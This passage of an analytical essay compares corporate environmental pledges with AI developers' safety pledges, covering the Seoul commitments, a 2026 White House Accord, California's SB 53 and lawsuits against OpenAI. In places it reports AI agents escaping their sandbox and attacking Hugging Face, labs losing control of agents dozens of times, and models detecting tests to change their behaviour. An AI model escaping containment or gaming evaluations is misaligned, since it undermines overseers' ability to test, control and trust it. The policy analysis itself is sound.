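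Few of the companies seem to have expected to change much. When the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked signatories whether their boards had approved the decision to sign, nearly all of those that replied said no. A chief executive would normally ask the board before changing the company's purpose, but not before signing a description of what it already does.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

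ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024. They each had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. By March 2025, ten of them were on METR's list of companies with published frameworks.

| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
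| Between the Seoul summit and the end of February 2025 | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI |
| Not on METR's list in March 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The first three companies already had frameworks, so they could keep this part of the promise without doing anything new. The seven in the middle row are the best evidence that the promise had an effect. Several of them could have published at any time over nearly nine months but did so within days of the summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

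Publishing a document is easier than following it, and the documents varied. xAI's first framework was a draft, and the company promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

The six companies in the last row faced no formal penalty and remained signatories. A reader who saw only the joint list of Seoul signatories would have given Mistral AI and Microsoft equal credit. Telling such companies apart requires a record of what each one did after signing.

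### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 had several of the same motives as the chemical companies. Four of them had just confirmed containment failures, and the public was hearing about rogue agents across the industry. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on.

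The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text, which sets out four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls must monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking other systems. The internal team and the board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems.

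The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The original Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several, which CNA (2026) lists:

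| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The wording on the board committee is also weaker than the rest, because a company can aim to hold a meeting in January and still keep its word if it takes place in March.

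The Accord is stricter than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, but it has less behind it than the version with outside certification.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Responsible Care from 2005 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Adopt the codes | Adopt the programme and obtain certification | Sign |
| Monitoring | Companies assess themselves | Accredited auditors check management systems | An internal team and an outside auditor check controls |
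| Publication | Companies report to the association | Members must disclose environmental information | Auditors report to a board committee |
| Expulsion | In the rules, but unused by 2000 | In the rules | No published provision |

Companies did not have to pass any published test before signing the Accord, so a signature is weak evidence of a company's safety record. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Seoul commitments, are not among the Accord's six signatories. They can still benefit if the Accord improves the industry's reputation, or suffer if a signatory has a serious accident.

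**Monitoring.** The Accord improves on the self-assessments of the 1990s mainly by using an outside auditor. But the auditor checks whether controls are working as intended, much as Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems, so badly designed controls could still pass. The signatories have not agreed on a maximum number of escapes or any other result that would count as failure.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, so it would benefit from strict rules about who may do the work. Her question still matters, because six companies could hire six auditors with different methods and standards, and a company that wants an easy audit could choose a lenient auditor.

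None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The board committee will learn about a failure, but customers, competitors and the other signatories may not. That weakens the informal pressure that a programme without penalties depends on, because executives can't shame a competitor over a report they have never seen. A short public summary naming the auditor, the systems it examined and the number of unresolved problems would help, and would reveal little to an attacker.

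The Accord's published terms include no expulsion or other penalty for a company that ignores them. The White House could exclude the company from future meetings or criticise it publicly, but that decision would depend on politics as well as safety. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but he didn't assign any of them to check compliance with the Accord, so AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's regulator.

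Some features of the Accord make free-riding less likely. It has only six members, so each can watch the others closely, and each is large enough to lose a great deal if the public turns against AI. Agents that break out of tests also resemble chemical accidents more than routine pollution, because they can damage the developer's own systems, lead to lawsuits and bring it bad publicity. The fall in accidents under Responsible Care therefore suggests that sharing methods could help here even without penalties.

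That reasoning is weaker for harms that outsiders can't easily trace to a developer, such as a model's contribution to a criminal's research. It is also weaker when safety work delays a release, because a competitor may take the developer's customers, whereas nuclear companies faced little competition for theirs.

As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines had passed. It was not yet known which auditors all six companies would choose, whether those auditors would examine models used only inside the company, or what the minimum standards would contain. In January, outsiders will easily be able to confirm whether each company has appointed an auditor, but to learn whether the audits change anything, they will need to know what the auditors found and whether any company delayed or restricted a model as a result.

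## Audits, reporting law and liability for false claims

Companies usually decide what to publish about a voluntary pledge, and few pay anything if they mislead readers. Governments can change this in four ways. The table applies each to the manufacturer that pledged to cut its emissions by 40% by 2030.

| Instrument | What the manufacturer has to do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Publish its emissions every year | Emit as much as before |
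| Assurance | Let an outside auditor check the figures | Miss its target, if it reports the miss |
| Liability for misleading claims | Avoid claiming a 25% cut when it has made a 10% cut | Stop making claims |
| Rules on conduct | Keep its emissions below a limit, or pay for each tonne | Make no pledge at all |

Only a rule on conduct limits emissions directly. The other instruments depend on someone using the information, such as a customer who changes supplier or a manager who sees that a competitor is doing better.

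### Emissions after reporting became compulsory

Since late 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their total Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports, but the law doesn't require them to cut those emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the companies cut emissions anyway.

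The researchers used data from the EU's carbon market, in which power stations, steelworks and other large plants must report their emissions and have them verified by accredited outsiders. They traced each plant to its owner and used difference-in-differences to compare the UK companies with listed companies from other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. The UK companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales also fell by about 10%, so the cut did not come only from shrinking sales, and their gross profit margins did not change significantly.

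The plants measured their emissions the same way before and after 2013, so better measurement can't explain the fall. But the data cover only European plants, so they wouldn't show whether a company had moved production elsewhere. UK power producers also faced an extra charge on emissions in these years, which could also explain any cuts they made.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) earlier estimated it at 14–18% in a working paper. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law, using companies' reports to CDP and data providers' estimates. The published 8% is more reliable because it is based on verified emissions and passed peer review.

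A rule adopted in 2010 has required thousands of US industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Tomar focused on facilities whose emissions were largely unknown before the rule, so he had to estimate what they had emitted earlier. The British study has a more reliable baseline, but the two estimates are close.

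They are also close to the 8.5% that Sun and colleagues estimated for companies with SBTi targets. Those companies chose to set a target, but companies had little choice about whether a reporting law covered them. The studies of reporting laws are therefore less affected by selection bias and provide better evidence of cause and effect.

### Pressure from the public and from peers

Downar and colleagues think the British law worked by publicly shaming companies. Anyone could already look up each plant's emissions, and more than two-thirds of the companies were already reporting to CDP. The law let readers find a company's total emissions in its annual report without tracing who owned each plant. Similarly, American mining companies became safer after a law made them include already public safety records in their annual reports.

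A version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the emissions cuts to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. It also finds that, after accounting for market movements, share prices rose for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and fell for those that disclosed high ones.

Tomar found that facilities were comparing themselves with their better-performing peers. He too had expected to find outside pressure, according to SMU Cox, his business school. If the manager of a cement plant learns that a competitor emits 20% less per tonne of cement, she knows that a cut is possible and can look for the reason. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems not to have reduced them, which fits this explanation, because plants couldn't see their competitors' figures.

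Tomar also found that companies seemed to act because they were worried about future legislation. The reporting rule may therefore have worked partly because managers expected a later rule to limit what companies could do. If they had been sure no limits were coming, they might have looked at their competitors' figures and done nothing.

Neither explanation fits both countries well. British plants could compare themselves with their peers before 2013, and American companies did not have to publish a total that might embarrass them. Both mechanisms probably exist. Either way, readers need comparable figures. Downar and colleagues note that emissions are unusual among sustainability topics in having a common physical unit that outsiders can verify.

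Compulsory reporting has done less to hold companies to their pledges than to cut their emissions. Companies' 2020 targets disappeared more often in countries with compulsory disclosure. Amin reports that the share of large emitters disclosing their material Scope 3 emissions rose from 36% to 49% in a year, but about three-quarters of the companies whose targets his team assessed were still out of line with the Paris goals for 2035. Companies that do cut emissions tend to operate under carbon prices, climate laws or similar limits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that governments needing a cut much larger than 8% will have to regulate conduct.

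### Who pays the auditor

Most assurance of sustainability reports is "limited", meaning the auditor does relatively little checking and states only that it found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong. Under "reasonable" assurance, which is closer to a financial audit, the auditor does more work and states that the figures are right. The International Federation of Accountants found that 69% of the large companies it reviewed obtained some assurance for 2022, most of it limited. A company can often choose which figures the auditor checks, so an assured report may still be selective.

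The company normally hires and pays the auditor as well. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. The state required highly polluting plants to have yearly audits, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator and randomly selected some of 473 plants for a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements.

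Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because the operators expected the regulator to learn the true figures.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Auditors of sustainability reports in richer markets also have reputations to protect. But the signatories of the White House Accord will hire their own auditors too, and nobody has announced independent checks on those auditors' work.

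### Penalties that make companies say less

A penalty for misleading people can lead a company to tell the whole truth or to say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell's 2011 model shows when each is likely.

Suppose one of a company's two plants became cleaner this year and the other became dirtier. The company can publish only the good result, publish both or publish neither. If it hides the bad result, an activist has a 50% chance of discovering this, and the company would then lose $8 million in business, so the expected loss is $4 million. The table shows what each choice is worth to a company that customers already trust and to one they distrust.

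| What the company publishes | Trusted company | Distrusted company |
|---|---|---|
| Good result only, no activist | $6 million | $6 million |
| Good result only, with the activist | $2 million | $2 million |
| Both results | $3 million | $3 million |
| Nothing | $4 million | $1 million |

Without the activist, both companies publish only the good result. With the activist, the distrusted company publishes both results and the trusted one publishes nothing. Customers assume the trusted company's plants are fine, so it loses little by staying silent. The distrusted company needs the good news, even if bad news comes with it.

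In the model, a company can safely stay silent partly because customers can't tell whether it is hiding a result or never measured it. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for encouraging companies to adopt environmental management systems, since a company's silence looks worse if everyone knows it measures its pollution. Compulsory reporting goes further by removing the option to stay silent.

Some companies keep quiet about their climate targets, a practice known as greenhushing. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022, and almost a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey is modest evidence because South Pole sells climate services, and the companies may have had reasons other than legal risk.

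In June 2024 Canada changed its competition law so that a company making environmental claims about its business must back them up using an internationally recognised method, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Within days the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website, and the timing leaves little doubt that the new law was the cause. Whether the public lost anything depends on how accurate the deleted claims were, because people are better off without misleading ones.

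### Two greenwashing penalties

In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised DWS, a German asset manager, for misleading clients about ESG. DWS had marketed itself as a leader that built ESG research into its investment decisions, but the commission found that DWS's American subsidiary had not adequately carried out parts of its ESG policy. The subsidiary paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings, and in 2025 the parent company accepted a €25 million fine from German prosecutors. This was policy-practice decoupling, and it was unlawful because DWS had told clients it was following the policy.

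Regulators can also act on a pledge before its deadline. In August 2025 Italy's competition authority fined the company that runs Shein's European websites €1 million for misleading environmental claims. These included the fashion retailer's promises to cut its emissions by 25% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. The authority called the promises vague and pointed out that Shein's emissions had risen in 2023 and 2024.

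### European law on green claims

EU consumer law now regulates such promises in more detail. Since 27 September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance to consumers has needed a detailed, realistic and public plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and the company must make the findings available. The rules also ban vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can prove excellent environmental performance, and they ban claims that a product is climate neutral because the company bought offsets.

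A company can no longer use a net-zero target in its advertising to European consumers without a plan and an outside check. It can still miss the target, and it can avoid these duties by leaving the target out of its advertising.

Other EU measures have stalled or shrunk. The proposed Green Claims Directive would have required companies to have their environmental claims verified before using them. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiations stopped. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The original law would have covered many companies with 250 employees. The revision also dropped the plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance.

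The EU has tightened the rules on what companies can claim while requiring fewer of them to report. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, this combination encourages silence, because a company that doesn't have to report can avoid the risk of making a misleading claim by publishing nothing.

### What AI safety laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks, which had been voluntary, a legal requirement. It applies most heavily to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models and govern themselves internally, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring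 more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

The developer must then follow its framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish the results of its risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

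SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer can comply by promising little and keeping its word, but may be breaking the law if it promises a great deal and does only most of it. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Other laws differ in how far they regulate conduct:

| Law | Main duties | Does it require the developer to act safely? |
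|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report certain incidents, make no misleading statements | Only as far as the developer's own framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Only as far as the developer's own framework does |
| Illinois's audit duty, from 2028 | Undergo an outside audit | Not through the audit alone |
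| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes, but the developer helps define acceptable risk |

New York nearly adopted a rule on conduct. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

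The value of an audit in Illinois will depend on whether the auditor checks the developer against an outside standard or only against the developer's own framework.

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers have to reduce the risks as well as describe them. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk but requires it to justify them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer that SB 53 fully covers.

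All of these laws depend on tests that developers can interpret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works for simple systems whose workings are secret, but works less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. A developer could then honestly publish a reassuring result that was wrong. Rost rated six governance arrangements alone and offers his conclusions as hypotheses, but the problem applies to any law that relies on reported test results.

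### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

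OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

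Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. This is a strong point, because a developer that waits until release day to interpret its framework can choose an interpretation that the model satisfies.

But OpenAI's defence might succeed even if its critics read the framework more accurately, since the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Proving a violation would mean showing what the framework required and that OpenAI failed to do it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone with access to OpenAI's records examined the claim. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out how little the law requires: "adopt a voluntary safety plan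 of your choice" and be honest about it.

### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

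Lawmakers had narrowed the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public therefore learns least about models that developers use internally, like the unreleased model involved in the attack.

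In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that OpenAI wanted rules on conduct that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to meet stronger security requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that the rules would also burden smaller competitors, and that OpenAI could have both safety and competitive motives. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that young companies often can't absorb such costs.

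### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, without relying on SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

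In its unfair competition claim, California alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people, so the company's statements are central. The nuisance claim concerns the danger of the testing itself, and the state could win it even if OpenAI had never made a safety promise.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. A few hundred would cost OpenAI very little, but 400,000 would cost each defendant $1 billion.

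OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure became public through a lawsuit, not through SB 53's reporting duty. No court has ruled on the allegations.

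Four days earlier, advocacy groups including Public Citizen had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their complaint, filed by Platkin LLP (2026), relies on the same unfair competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the state because they must show that they lost money or property because of the alleged conduct.

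Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it accepts outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could also lead to cases over deceptive statements. None of these actions has yet established that a developer unlawfully broke a safety promise.

### Would liability make safety frameworks vaguer?

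Lyon and Maxwell's model gives a reason to expect vaguer pledges when companies can be held liable for false claims. A prosecutor has something definite to prove if a developer wrote "we will pause training if a model passes this test", but not if it wrote "we will take appropriate measures". A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements also gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all.

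Recent changes to safety frameworks seem to fit. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger levels.

But the weakening began before California passed the law, since Anthropic's wider exception for competitors' conduct and OpenAI's own exception are both older. A maximum penalty of $1 million also seems too small to make a developer rewrite its main safety policy, although a large judgment in the California case would change that.

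Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that a developer can keep its ambitious promises outside the text it is legally bound to follow. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further. The pause pledge was not in the compliance framework, which makes SB 53 a less likely reason for dropping it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers both documents, but proving that a statement was misleading is harder than proving that a developer skipped a required step.

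Liability may also change the kind of promise developers make. A developer can be fairly sure that it will publish a report every six months, but not that it will be willing to stop training when a competitor is ahead, so its lawyers will prefer the promise to publish. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved in this direction by removing the duty to pause and adding duties to report, but the same change would make sense for a company worried only about competitors.

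A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by counting the numerical thresholds, deadlines and required actions in each framework before and after January 2026, and comparing developers above and below $500 million in revenue. With so few developers, the result would be suggestive at best. A framework's length would be a poor measure, because SB 53 requires frameworks to cover many topics and a developer can cover them all in general terms.

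Legislators can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 already makes silence risky for large developers, because they must publish something on each required topic. A law could also require them to name the test for each dangerous capability, the result that would trigger action and the action they would take. Developers would still choose the thresholds, but they would find it harder to claim, after releasing a model, that the wording was ambiguous.

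## Whether the environmental evidence carries over to AI developers

Too few AI safety pledges have come due for anyone to measure how often developers keep them. Environmental research offers a substitute, if the two cases are alike enough. The argument for using it has four steps:

1. If nobody verifies or enforces an environmental pledge, it is weak evidence of what the company will do.
2. It is weak because the company gains by announcing it, has to pay to keep it, can hide what it does and can change the terms.
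3. AI developers are in the same position.
4. Their safety pledges therefore deserve similar caution.

### Are environmental pledges weak evidence?

In the largest study of outcomes, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of companies with emissions targets for 2020 reported meeting them, which seems to contradict the first step.

But many of those companies might have cut their emissions without a target, and researchers who tried to isolate the targets' effect found modest or uncertain cuts. So the first step holds if it means that a pledge is weak evidence that a company will do something it would not have done otherwise. Readers of a safety pledge most need to know whether it will change what the developer does. Developers already have a reason to fix faults their customers complain about, so the pledge matters when a model would sell well but might be dangerous.

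The evidence doesn't support treating pledges as worthless, because several of the studies were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

### Do the four causes explain the weakness?

No study has separated the four causes, but there is some evidence for each. Companies gained better press and ratings when they announced targets and, on average, suffered no detectable penalty when they missed them. Nearly a third of the 2020 targets disappeared. Emissions fell by about 8% in both Britain and the United States after companies had to publish them, which suggests that secrecy matters. Cost seems to matter too, because Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, which are expensive for the company that has them, without reducing routine pollution.

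Companies' 2020 targets disappeared more often in countries where the law requires more disclosure. If secrecy were the main problem, companies in those countries should have kept more of their pledges. The best reply is that the causes interact, so a company that can no longer hide a missed target may drop it instead. The same could happen at an AI developer that gives evaluators access but remains free to rewrite its policy before they find a breach.

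### Are AI developers in the same position?

**Rewards for announcing.** Nobody has measured what a developer gains from a safety pledge, so the evidence is circumstantial. Wildeford observes that companies often make bold ethical commitments while the public is watching and retreat when business conditions change. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested its work on a military project. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

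Wildeford also gives a reason to expect penalties for broken pledges. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers adopt a practice they have promised, a developer that skips it could have to pay for the resulting harm. But someone must first suffer harm and prove what caused it, so a developer could still break its promises for years without paying anything.

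The cost of keeping a safety pledge varies a great deal. An AI agent that stays within its instructions is safer and more useful, so a developer can recover some of what it spends on making agents do this. Withholding a model that customers want brings no such return. The environmental comparison is therefore closest for promises to delay or withhold a model, and weakest for safety work that also improves the product.

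Outsiders can see less of what happens inside an AI developer than inside a steelworks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that developers need hugely expensive equipment and energy to make one. An inspector could therefore watch the data centres. However, electricity use alone would not show whether the computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions, so it couldn't confirm that a developer had paused training.

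The largest AI developers have less freedom to change their pledges than most companies with emissions targets. Under California's SB 53, they must follow their published safety frameworks and explain any changes, whereas an American manufacturer can usually drop a voluntary target without explaining why. Some AI safety pledges are therefore now legally enforceable. But developers can still weaken their frameworks or make promises outside them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

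The third step therefore holds better for some pledges than for others. Even where it holds, the conclusion could be wrong if AI developers differ from other companies in ways that make their pledges more or less reliable.

### Differences between the two cases

Companies' carbon dioxide emissions can be compared in tonnes, but experts have no agreed unit for the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. Developers instead test models for dangerous abilities. Rost notes that these tests can reveal an ability but can't prove that a model lacks it, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges.

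If evaluators ask a model 100 times to complete a dangerous task and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, criminals who tried 1,000 times could expect about 30 successes. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Rost cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy. Promises about the level of risk therefore deserve more caution than promises about emissions. Promises to publish a report or hire an auditor don't have this problem, because anyone can check whether they were kept.

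The small number of developers makes any estimate of how often they keep pledges less certain. Suppose seven developers make a pledge and five keep it. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. For the 1,041 companies with 2020 targets, the same calculation gives a range of 58% to 64%. A few kept or broken AI pledges therefore shouldn't change a reader's general expectations much, whether hopeful or sceptical. But journalists and evaluators can follow seven companies far more closely than a thousand, so they may learn enough about one developer to rely less on averages.

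Many safety promises also apply only once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Outsiders can use a manufacturer's emissions in 2027 to help judge whether it will meet a 2030 target, but they have no similar evidence of what a developer will do when it must withhold a model if it has never had to before. This is a reason for more caution, although models have already reached some lower thresholds, which provides some evidence of how developers behave. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its third-level security standard days before first applying it.

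AI could also cause harm that nobody can put right. Wildeford cites a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. But after a large enough AI disaster, there might be no chance to write a better law. This makes misplaced trust in a developer more dangerous, though it doesn't in itself make the developer more likely to break its word.

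It can also weaken a developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to the people at risk. But if the developer could lose at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution saves it an average of only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this as "judgment-proofness", meaning that a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Volkswagen, by contrast, survived more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and criminal charges after it cheated on emissions tests.

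Competition adds to the pressure on AI developers and makes a promise to pause harder to keep than most environmental promises. A developer that falls behind may lose a market worth far more than what a company saves by missing an emissions target. Researchers at the think tank RAND list competitive pressure among the reasons to question whether the industry can regulate its own security.

One benefit of AI's fast pace is that outsiders don't have to wait decades for evidence or rules. In Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability*, Suvrat Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, writes that sustainability reporting took more than 25 years to go from a first framework to compulsory standards. California made safety frameworks compulsory a little over two years after Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Dhanorkar still worries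 that AI is advancing too quickly for the rules to catch up.

The strongest reason to trust AI developers' pledges more than environmental ones is that some AI leaders and employees say they fear a catastrophe themselves. A single developer's model could cause a disaster that harms its own staff and business, whereas one steelmaker's emissions barely affect the climate its executives live in. Developers may therefore want to keep some pledges even if nobody checks, just as chemical companies wanted to avoid explosions.

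A developer's fear is better evidence that it is sincere than that it will act safely. Fear can be a reason to hurry if a developer believes that a less careful competitor will otherwise get there first. Good intentions also don't prevent mistakes. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 41%. Trout describes this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, and adds that the founders of technology start-ups are famously optimistic and overconfident.

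| Difference | Effect on confidence in AI pledges | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk has no agreed unit | Lowers it | Anyone can check promises to publish a report or hire an auditor |
| There are only a few developers | Makes any estimate less certain | Outsiders can follow each one closely |
| Many promises apply only at a threshold | Lowers it | Models have reached some lower thresholds |
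| Nobody could put a catastrophe right | Makes misplaced trust more costly and weakens deterrence | Developers still face lawsuits and lost customers after smaller failures |
| Competition is faster and success may be worth more | Lowers it, especially for promises to pause | Evidence and laws can arrive sooner |
| Some developers fear the harm themselves | Raises it | They may hurry to stay ahead of a less careful competitor |
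| The law makes large developers follow their frameworks | Raises it | They can change the frameworks |

Whether these differences call for more or less caution depends on the pledge. A promise to publish a risk report every six months costs little, has a date and requires no measure of risk or threshold. The environmental record may make such a promise look less reliable than it is, especially if the law requires the report. A promise to stop training a dangerous model depends on disputed tests, applies only in rare circumstances and would hurt the developer most when a competitor is close behind. It deserves more caution than a typical emissions target, unless the developer's own fear of the harm is strong enough to outweigh these problems.

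### Machinewashing, ethics washing and safety-washing

Other writers have compared AI companies with greenwashers, though seldom to predict whether the companies would keep their pledges. In 2022 the business ethics researchers Peter Seele and Mario Schultz used "machinewashing" to mean misleading people about the ethics of AI systems through words, omissions or actions, and they also included lobbying to prevent stricter rules. They wanted to define the problem and suggest research questions, and they warned against using ideas about greenwashing without checking that they apply to AI.

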